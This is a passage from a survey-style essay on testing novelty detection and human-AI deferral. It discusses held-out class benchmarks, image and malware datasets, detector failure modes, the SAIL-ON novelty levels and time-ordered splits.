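Pearson (2024) describes such a system in an earlier thesis of the same name. For each new case, the system measures how common similar cases were among the fraudulent and the legitimate training examples. If the case is too unusual for both groups, it goes straight to the expert with the best average record. Otherwise, a learned rule chooses between the AI and the experts. When experts have limited time, the system prioritizes the unusual cases.

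The tests used synthetic bank account applications that a first model had flagged as possible fraud. Pearson added noise to 20% of the test cases and assigned 40% of all cases to simulated experts. The table shows weighted errors per 100 cases, with a missed fraud counted as 1 and a wrongly refused application as about 0.06.

| Noise | Switching | Learned deferral only | Unusual cases to humans, rest to AI | Random deferral |
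|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical fields only | 5.06 | 5.07 | 5.36 | 5.25 |
| Low, all fields | 5.18 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium, all fields | 5.25 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High, all fields | 4.83 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

Switching helped most under heavy noise and made almost no difference when only the numerical fields were noisy. Across a larger set of tests, learned deferral usually beat the simple rule of sending unusual cases to humans when the noise was mild, but usually did worse when it was stronger. These results support switching only for covariate shift. Pearson didn't hold out any type of fraud, and the share of noisy cases was always 20%, so the tests don't show how the system would perform if unfamiliar cases suddenly became more common.

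Sending every unfamiliar case to a person can be a mistake under covariate shift, because the AI may still do better than the human on cases that are only slightly unusual. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) proposes a similar scheme but tunes the detector for this reason. The same reason doesn't apply to an unseen class, because the AI has no correct label to give.

### Baselines for a fair test

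A team's score means little without other scores from the same cases. These are the accuracies for the opening example, assuming that the human's mistakes are independent of the AI's:

| Policy | 1% unknown (%) | 50% unknown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95.0 | 48.0 |
| Human alone | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Random deferral, same workload | 94.2 | 63.2 |
| The team's rejector | 95.0 | 83.6 |
| Deferring exactly the unknown cases | 95.8 | 88.0 |
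| Perfect deferral, same workload | 99.0 | 89.6 |

Random deferral sends the human as many cases as the rejector does but chooses them at random. With half the cases unknown, it raises accuracy from 48% to 63.2%, so 15 of the team's 36 points of improvement over the AI come just from giving the person more cases. In Pearson's test with noisy numerical fields, sending unusual cases to humans did slightly worse than random deferral, though the difference was within the margin of error. Comparing the team only with the AI would not have shown that selecting unusual cases had no clear advantage over random deferral.

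Papers use "perfect deferral" in two senses. Jakubik and colleagues meant deferring every unknown case and no others, which tests only the detection of unknowns and can require a different workload. A stricter version defers the cases where the human does best relative to the AI. For a fixed review budget, *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) describes ranking the cases by the human's loss minus the AI's and deferring those with the lowest values. No real rejector could match this, because it requires knowing the answers in advance.

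Some papers rescale their results so that random performance scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. At the workloads in the table, the same rejector would score 0.17 with 1% unknowns and 0.77 with 50%, so even a score adjusted this way needs to be reported with the share of unknowns.

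## Does a held-out class stand in for something really new?

Suppose researchers leave trucks out of a system's training, and its detector flags them in the test. To conclude that the detector would also flag a kind of vehicle that nobody has built yet, the researchers must assume that the trucks were new to the system and that their images differed from the known ones only in category. They must also assume that the detector flagged the trucks because they were new, not because of something that happened to come with the newness, and that future classes will resemble the ones researchers hold out. Experiments have cast doubt on all four assumptions.

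### Classes the system has already met

Leaving a class out of the training set makes it new only if the system hasn't learned about it somewhere else. Many image classifiers now start from a pretrained network. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, point out that the pretraining data of models such as CLIP and ChatGPT is not public, so nobody can build a set of classes known to be new to these models.

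They tested one CLIP-based detector anyway. It was nearly perfect on held-out CIFAR-100 classes, which they attribute to CLIP's pretraining on a huge collection of captioned images. In another test, they used a network pretrained on ImageNet and took the unknown classes from SUN397, a collection of scenes. They describe SUN397's categories as completely different from ImageNet's, but the unknown classes were outdoor scenes such as mountains and hills, and ImageNet has at least one outdoor scene class, "lakeside".

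A test can be fair even if the model has already seen the held-out classes. A company that builds a product on CLIP will also use CLIP in the field, and most of the unknown classes its customers meet will be ordinary things missing from the product's list. A test with held-out horses is a reasonable guide to how the product will handle those, but a poor one for a disease or machine that didn't exist when OpenAI trained CLIP. Rozumnyi and colleagues found that CLIP-like models are much worse at rejecting unknown images without the correct names to compare them with, and something really new may not have a name yet.

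Some test sets have the opposite fault of including known classes among their "unknown" images. Bitterwolf and colleagues found many such images in the test sets for ImageNet, and smaller benchmarks have them too. In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) note that TinyImageNet, a common source of unknowns for CIFAR-10, contains cats, dogs, frogs and birds, which are also CIFAR-10 classes.

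*ImageNet-OOD* lists further overlaps. One test set has "pastry dough" as an unknown class although "dough" is a known one. Other unknown classes have different names from known classes but show the same things. For example, nearly every image of an Aqualung, a breathing apparatus, shows a scuba diver wearing one, and "scuba diver" is a known class.

The researchers therefore built a cleaner set, also called ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. They started from the full ImageNet collection and removed every class that WordNet places above or below a known one. They also removed all organisms, because WordNet sorts living things inconsistently and doesn't, for example, put "cattle" under "herbivore". They then spent 20 hours choosing classes by eye and six more removing mislabelled images. Because the set has no new animals or plants, it can't test whether a detector would notice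 a new species.

It isn't always clear whether a held-out class is new. A network trained on dogs and vehicles may have learned only to tell animals from vehicles. A cat isn't among its labels, but the network's features may represent it as just another animal.

### Changes that come along with the category

Ahmed and Courville asked how little a detector needs to learn to pass the usual tests. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, they fitted a simple statistical model to the colour values of individual pixels, ignoring shapes and objects. Its average precision was between 97% and 99.8% on four of five standard sets of unknown images. On the fifth, a set of scenes cropped to mostly uniform patches, it scored 58%, while a crude measure of how many edges an image contains scored about 87.5%.

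They then held out one CIFAR-10 class at a time, and the colour model averaged 11%. Average precision depends on the share of unknowns in the test, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the others. But with one class in ten held out, random guessing would score about 10%, so the model did barely better than chance. Pixel colour can be used to identify which dataset an image comes from, but it gives very little information about what is in the image.

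This is a strong argument for class splits over tests that bring in a second dataset, and Ahmed and Courville recommend them for that reason. But they also found that classes in the same dataset can differ in more than category. Ringneck snakes are small, so people usually photograph them in somebody's hand, while race cars are usually photographed on a race track. A detector could flag a held-out race car because of the track. They advise holding out each class in turn, so that one such difference can't decide the result.

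Wang and colleagues measured the two kinds of shift separately on ImageNet and found that a standard network detected changes of style better than changes of category. With the maximum logit, its AUROC was 87% for artistic renditions of known classes. For new classes, it was 80% on the easy set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark and 75% on the hard set. Known objects in the benchmark's images may explain part of the gap.

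The *ImageNet-OOD* experiments tested the two shifts against each other, using images of new classes that researchers had checked by hand. The table shows how well detectors separated new classes from three kinds of images of known classes, as AUROCs in percent averaged over 13 networks.

| Detector | New classes vs known classes in artworks | New classes vs known classes in sketches | New classes vs ordinary known photographs |
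|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 48.0 | 46.4 | 79.8 |
| Maximum logit | 40.4 | 41.0 | 80.5 |
| ASH-B | 46.2 | 41.8 | 79.5 |
| ViM | 35.9 | 31.8 | 79.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 36.9 | 26.3 | 59.3 |

All nine detectors in the experiment scored below 50% on artworks and on sketches, which means they were more likely to flag a sketch of a class the network had been trained on than a photograph of a class it hadn't. A person who received the rejected images would mostly see objects from those trained classes in an unfamiliar style.

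The newer detectors had looked much better on OpenImage-O, an earlier hand-checked set from a different source of photographs. ASH-B, which discards many of the network's activations before scoring, beat the softmax score by 5.5 points there but was 0.3 points worse on ImageNet-OOD. Some of the newer detectors' apparent progress may therefore come from differences between photograph collections, although the two sets also contain different classes.

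Enlarging a photograph can change how familiar a detector rates it, even when the classifier still recognises the object. One network recognised a photograph of an ostrich with almost complete confidence, and the detector ViM rated the photograph more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers enlarged it, the network was still 98% confident that it showed an ostrich, but ViM rated it more familiar than only 62% of those images.

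In one of these experiments, the researchers applied the detectors to networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so the detectors should have no basis for scoring one image as more familiar than another, and the AUROC should be 50%. It was about 50% for the new classes, but the detectors consistently flagged blurred images and accepted noisy ones. Their scores therefore partly reflect image properties that have nothing to do with training.

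New classes often appear at the same time as the known classes change. A hospital may buy a new scanner in the same year that a new disease arrives. Chaudhari and colleagues simulated this with SUN397. They used indoor scenes, such as shopping places and workplaces, as the known classes and changed the mix of subtypes within each class between training and test. ARPL's AUROC for detecting the new outdoor scenes fell from 84% to 71% with this change.

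The paper's method, CoLOR, performed much better. It also uses unlabelled images from the new setting, and it trains several detection outputs on one network. Each output is trained to flag a different share of these unlabelled images and almost none of the training images. CoLOR then picks the output that flags the most unlabelled images while flagging less than 1% of the training images. This works if the known classes still look like some of the training images, however much their mix has changed. A rule that flags almost none of the training images will then leave most of the known images in the new setting unflagged too.

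CoLOR's AUROC fell only from 100% to 98% when the mix changed. These scores suggest that outdoor scenes were easy to tell from indoor ones. On CIFAR-100, where the known classes also shifted, CoLOR scored 77% and ARPL 76%.

Chaudhari and colleagues also explain why methods need some assumption of this kind. If the known classes can change in any way, no method can guarantee a result better than chance. An odd-looking tumour could be a new disease or a known one seen through a new scanner, and no method can tell which from unlabelled images alone.

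### What detectors respond to

Even a clean class split doesn't show why a detector succeeded. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most detectors don't measure the probability that an image belongs to a new class. Some measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose, and others measure how far the image's features lie from those of the training images.

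In their simplest example, the researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. It labelled 95% of the test images from these classes correctly. This required features that separate cats from airplanes and trucks, but not features that separate cats from dogs. When the researchers showed the network dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with those of the cats. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 54%, barely better than chance.

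To test whether this also happens in large networks, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both known and unknown images. A real detector couldn't be trained this way, because it would have no labelled examples of the unknowns. On difficult sets such as ImageNet-OOD, the classifier still couldn't separate the two groups completely. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, its AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect.

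Ordinary detectors do worse than they could because they give weight to features that don't help. Keeping only the combinations of features that best separated a particular set of unknowns raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best combinations for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at finding textures and wildlife photographs, so choosing the right features requires knowing beforehand what the unknowns look like.

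Detectors based on uncertainty fail in two ways. They flag ambiguous known images as unknown. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, and the AUROC for telling these from ImageNet-OOD images was only around 60%. The detectors also accept unknown images that the classifier labels with high confidence. Across 14 networks, with thresholds that kept 95% of the known images, the detectors accepted more than 60% of the unknown ones on average.

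More elaborate measures of uncertainty don't solve the problem. Bayesian methods, for instance, estimate how unsure the network should be about its own parameters, given the data it has seen. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, and it would disappear with unlimited data on the known classes, even though new classes could still turn up. In an experiment with three known classes, adding training data made a detector based on this uncertainty worse.

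Another method models what known inputs look like and flags the improbable ones. In a simple example from Li and colleagues, each input is a single number. The known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the unknown ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the known inputs treats numbers far from 0 in either direction as improbable, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A cruder rule that treats larger numbers as more likely to be unknown gets 0.92, so a better model of the known inputs can be a worse detector.

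However, the cruder rule does better only because the unknowns lie to the right. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 0.08, while the perfect model's would still be 0.86. Someone with no idea where the unknowns will be has good reason to prefer the model.

Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but this remedy has the same difficulty. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on how likely the input would be if it came from a new class, which nobody knows for classes that don't exist yet. The difficulty therefore comes less from particular detectors than from a limit on what anyone can learn from known classes alone.

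They describe the error that remains after linear classification as irreducible, but they looked only for a linear boundary, and only in the network's final features. Wang and colleagues found that photographs of house numbers cause unusual activity in the early layers of a network trained on CIFAR-10, and that the difference shrinks in later layers. A detector that used the early layers might recover some of the lost information. It would probably help less with held-out classes from the same dataset, which look much like the known ones in the early layers.

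A human-AI team usually wants to defer cases that the AI will get wrong, which often include ambiguous images from known classes. *ImageNet-OOD* also scored detectors on this task, counting both misclassified known images and images from new classes as cases to flag. The softmax score had an AUROC of 87% and the maximum logit 84%, although the maximum logit was slightly better at detecting new classes alone. It gained that lead by scoring misclassified known images as more familiar, but a team needs those images flagged.

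An uncertainty score can be useful for deciding which cases to defer to a person, even if it doesn't measure novelty. But that person can't tell from the score whether to choose between familiar labels or consider a new one, which matters a great deal in an outbreak of a new disease.

### Whether future classes resemble the held-out ones

Results vary widely with the choice of held-out class, even within one small dataset. When Ahmed and Courville held out each CIFAR-10 class in turn, the average precision of the softmax score ranged from 14% for automobiles to 49% for deer, with a mean of 35%. The standard deviation was about 11 points across the ten classes, compared with about 1 point across repeated runs with the same class held out. If the next new class came from the same pool as these ten, the average precision could easily be 25% or 45%.

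Future classes probably won't come from the same pool as the held-out ones. A category gets into a dataset like CIFAR-10 because people have already agreed on a name for it, photographed it many times and found it easy to label. A new disease may start with a handful of cases that doctors disagree about. A new machine fault may have no agreed description until engineers have taken several machines apart.

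Researchers can also tune their methods to the held-out classes without training on them. The detector ODIN has two settings, and Ahmed and Courville criticise choosing them separately for each set of unknown images, since nobody could do this for a class that hasn't appeared yet. When Ahmed and Courville fixed both settings in advance, ODIN's average lead over the softmax score on held-out CIFAR-10 classes was less than 2 points.

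Outlier Exposure, a popular training method, shows how much it can help when the unknowns in training resemble those in the test. The method adds unrelated images to the training data and teaches the network to be unsure about them. Wang and colleagues tested it with 300,000 random images. With CIFAR-10 as the known set and the maximum logit as the score, it raised the average AUROC on six common sets of unknowns from 94.4% to 98.6%.

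On the larger Semantic Shift Benchmark, the ranking reversed. Ordinary training averaged an AUROC of 84.1%, while Outlier Exposure averaged 80.8% with extra images from Places and 71.1% with extra images from YFCC15M, a general photograph collection. Wang and colleagues found that the random images in the small tests had closely resembled the test unknowns. Outlier Exposure generally did worse the more the test unknowns differed from the extra training images. On the ImageNet part of the benchmark, however, Outlier Exposure with Places images did slightly better than ordinary training.

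Li and colleagues got a similar result by giving a network an explicit "unseen" class. The known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the "unseen" training examples were cups and skyscrapers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as unseen because they resemble cups, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

### New to the world, to the sensors or to the system

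Class splits define novelty by a list of labels. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, start instead from everything an agent has encountered so far. A state of the world is new if it differs by more than some threshold from every state in that record:

min D(w, w′) > δ, taken over every earlier state w.

Here w′ is the current state, D measures how different two states are for the task at hand, and δ is the threshold. Sensors show the agent only part of the world, so the framework applies a similar test to what the sensors record. It also asks, separately, whether the agent itself treats the input as new. The three answers can disagree. Applied to images and network attacks, the main combinations are:

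| Name | New to the world | New in the observations | Treated as new by the agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous novelty | Yes | Yes | Yes | The AI flags its first truck |
| Ignored novelty | Yes | Yes | No | The AI labels its first truck "car" |
| Imperceptible novelty | Yes | No | Yes or no | A new attack is visible only in packet contents that the flow record leaves out |
| Faux novelty | No | Yes | Yes or no | A faulty camera distorts a picture of an ordinary car |

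The class splits described so far mostly test whether team members all recognize a new class or ignore it. The new R2L attacks in NSL-KDD are nearly imperceptible in the dataset's records, so a better detector would help only a little. The team would need records that include the data the connection carried.

Mistaking ordinary variation for novelty can be as damaging as missing an unknown. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) describes an underwater robot whose developers built its planning system in a simulator. Real sensor readings vary far more than simulated ones, even when nothing important has changed, so a system designed for the simulator tends to report discrepancies constantly in the open sea and can get stuck replanning. The developers had to simplify the sensor data before the robot could carry out any useful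 task.

The framework also distinguishes novelty from harm. Boult and colleagues simulated a cart that moves left and right to keep a pole upright. A controller designed for normal conditions did just as well when they made reasonable changes to gravity or the length of the pole, but it did worse when they added a constant sideways force to the cart. A class split has no harmless novelties, because giving an item from an unseen class any label from the old list counts as a mistake, even though calling a new kind of van a truck might not matter in a real car park.

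The three-way split treats each team member's experience as a separate list of classes. But a person's experience also includes how things behave and which things normally go together.

### New relations, rules, goals and events

DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) funds research on systems that can cope with unexpected changes. Its participants drew up a hierarchy of eight kinds of novelty, which Doctor and colleagues describe. In *NovPhy*, Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) built one example of each kind into a version of Angry Birds, a video game in which players fire birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs.

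| Level | What is new | Example in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | A thing that doesn't act on its own | A pig or block in a new colour |
| Agents | A thing that does act | A fan that blows objects sideways |
| Actions | How an outside agent behaves | A rising air current becomes stronger |
| Relations | How things are arranged | The slingshot stands on the right instead of the left |
| Interactions | How things affect each other | Round wooden blocks attract or repel other objects |
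| Rules | A constraint on everything | Gravity pulls upwards |
| Goals | What an outside agent is trying to do | The air current pushes objects down instead of up |
| Events | A series of changes that no agent chose | A storm starts after the first bird dies |

A held-out image class tests part of the first level, or part of the second if the class is an animal. A held-out type of attack might count as a new action. The remaining levels mostly can't be tested with a system that gives one label to each image or network flow.

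These other kinds of novelty are common in security. Suppose a receptionist's computer connects to the payroll server for the first time, using a valid password. The computer, the server and the type of connection are familiar, and only the relation between them is new. Or suppose an employee who has copied files every Friday as a backup starts copying them to sell. The goal has changed, but each flow could look the same as before. An experienced analyst might notice either change, but a benchmark of separate labelled flows gives them no chance to.

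Gamage and colleagues combined the eight novelties with five physical situations, such as rolling and falling, to make 40 kinds of test. Each trial starts with a random number of normal tasks and then switches to novel ones. A player detects the novelty correctly if it reports novelty only after the switch, and a separate measure counts how many novel tasks it sees before reporting. The trials also measure how well the player performs after the switch, so they test adaptation as well as detection.

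Human players did far better than the AI agents and adapted faster. But fans, magnets and storms were new only to the game, and the players knew about them from ordinary life. The designers also made the usual solution stop working after each switch. As they acknowledge, this makes the novelty easy to detect, because a player only has to notice that the old solution fails. In a clinic, however, a wrong diagnosis may have no visible consequences for months.

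### Attackers choose what is new

Attackers can choose methods that evade a detector, whereas new bird species don't evolve to fool a classifier. The average result over held-out attacks is then too optimistic. Every detector in Zaro's tests missed some held-out families far more often than others, and an attacker who knew the results would prefer the families it missed most often.

An attacker can't always replace one attack family with another, since a port scan finds open services but can't guess a password. Changing the details within a family is often easier. For example, an attacker could spread a scan over several days to keep the connection counts in the flow records low. A detector that caught every scan in the benchmark might miss all of these slow scans.

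Attackers can also target the team's human analysts, for example by triggering hundreds of harmless alerts to use up their time before the real attack begins. Testing for this would require an opponent who knows how the team works and can try several approaches, because a fixed set of held-out attacks can't adapt to the defence.

### Splitting by date

Malware researchers have a closer substitute for future classes, because they can often tell when a program first appeared. They train a detector on programs from before a certain date and test it on later ones. TESSERACT, a framework that Pendlebury and colleagues published in 2019, requires that every training program be older than every test program and that the test set contain a realistic share of malware. A random split breaks the first rule, so a detector can learn from a program released in June and then get credit for recognising a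 close relative from January.

The main advantage of a split by date is that the experimenter doesn't choose the unknown classes. They are whatever malware writers produced next, including programs designed to get past the defences of the time. The test also includes changes in known malware and in harmless software. This mixture is realistic for a team that wants to know how soon its detector will go out of date.

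It is less useful for finding out why a detector got worse. A drop in accuracy could come from new families of malware, new versions of old families or new kinds of harmless program. Researchers can tell these causes apart by reporting results separately for old and new families, if they know each program's family.

The dates in a time-ordered test have to span enough time for something to change. In Zaro's test, the detectors still caught nearly all the known attacks, but five days of staged traffic is too short to stand in for future traffic.

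Time-ordered tests also have gaps. Malware that nobody has identified is either missing from the data or labelled as harmless, so the results may not reflect the most successful new attacks. The attackers were also trying to evade the detectors of their day, not the one being tested. For a pretrained model, the relevant date is when its pretraining data ends. The pretraining data of a language model trained in 2026 may include detailed reports about 2024 malware, even if the researchers kept those programs out of the training set.

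### Novelties from a separate team

Another approach is to have separate groups design the novelties and the system. Doctor and colleagues explain that in SAIL-ON, some groups supplied the novelties and others built agents to detect and handle them. If the developers don't find out what the novelties are, they can't choose settings to suit them, as researchers have done with ODIN.

This removes one source of bias, but the designers are still limited by their imagination and by what their software can produce. Boult and colleagues argue that any theory that generates novelties from a fixed set of states and changes must be incomplete, because those states and changes together form another closed world. The same objection applies to a list of held-out classes, which is far shorter.

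Test novelties also don't stay secret. Gamage and colleagues provide a program that can generate unlimited tasks from their templates, which helps researchers repeat experiments but also lets future developers train on the same eight novelties. A test that depends on surprise needs new material for every round, and producing it costs money.

### Why researchers still hold out classes

Class splits take less work. Splitting CIFAR-10 requires no new images or labels, and anyone can repeat the test with the same classes. The known and unknown images also come from the same collection, which removes many of the differences that made the colour model look so good.

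This control lets experimenters study the effect of a single change in training. Ahmed and Courville added a second task, predicting how far an image had been rotated, which they hoped would make the network learn more about the shapes of objects. Accuracy on the known CIFAR-10 classes rose from 96.0% to 96.8%, and average precision in detecting the held-out class rose from 35% to 40%. Covering part of each training image also raised accuracy, to 96.3%, but didn't improve detection, so accuracy on the known classes alone wouldn't have shown which change helped detection.

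The gains were smaller on harder splits. For six kinds of spider, the softmax score had an average precision of 21%, or 23% with the rotation task, compared with about 17% for random guessing. Ahmed and Courville included such splits because real applications often involve fine distinctions, for example when a nature app has to refer a possible new species to an expert.

Failures on a class split are also easier to interpret than successes. When a detector catches a held-out class, the reason may be prior exposure, an unusual background or a lucky choice of class. When it misses held-out dogs, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, it doesn't catch new classes in general. It might still catch classes that are less like the known ones, which are usually easier to detect, but a hospital or security centre can't choose which unknowns it will meet.
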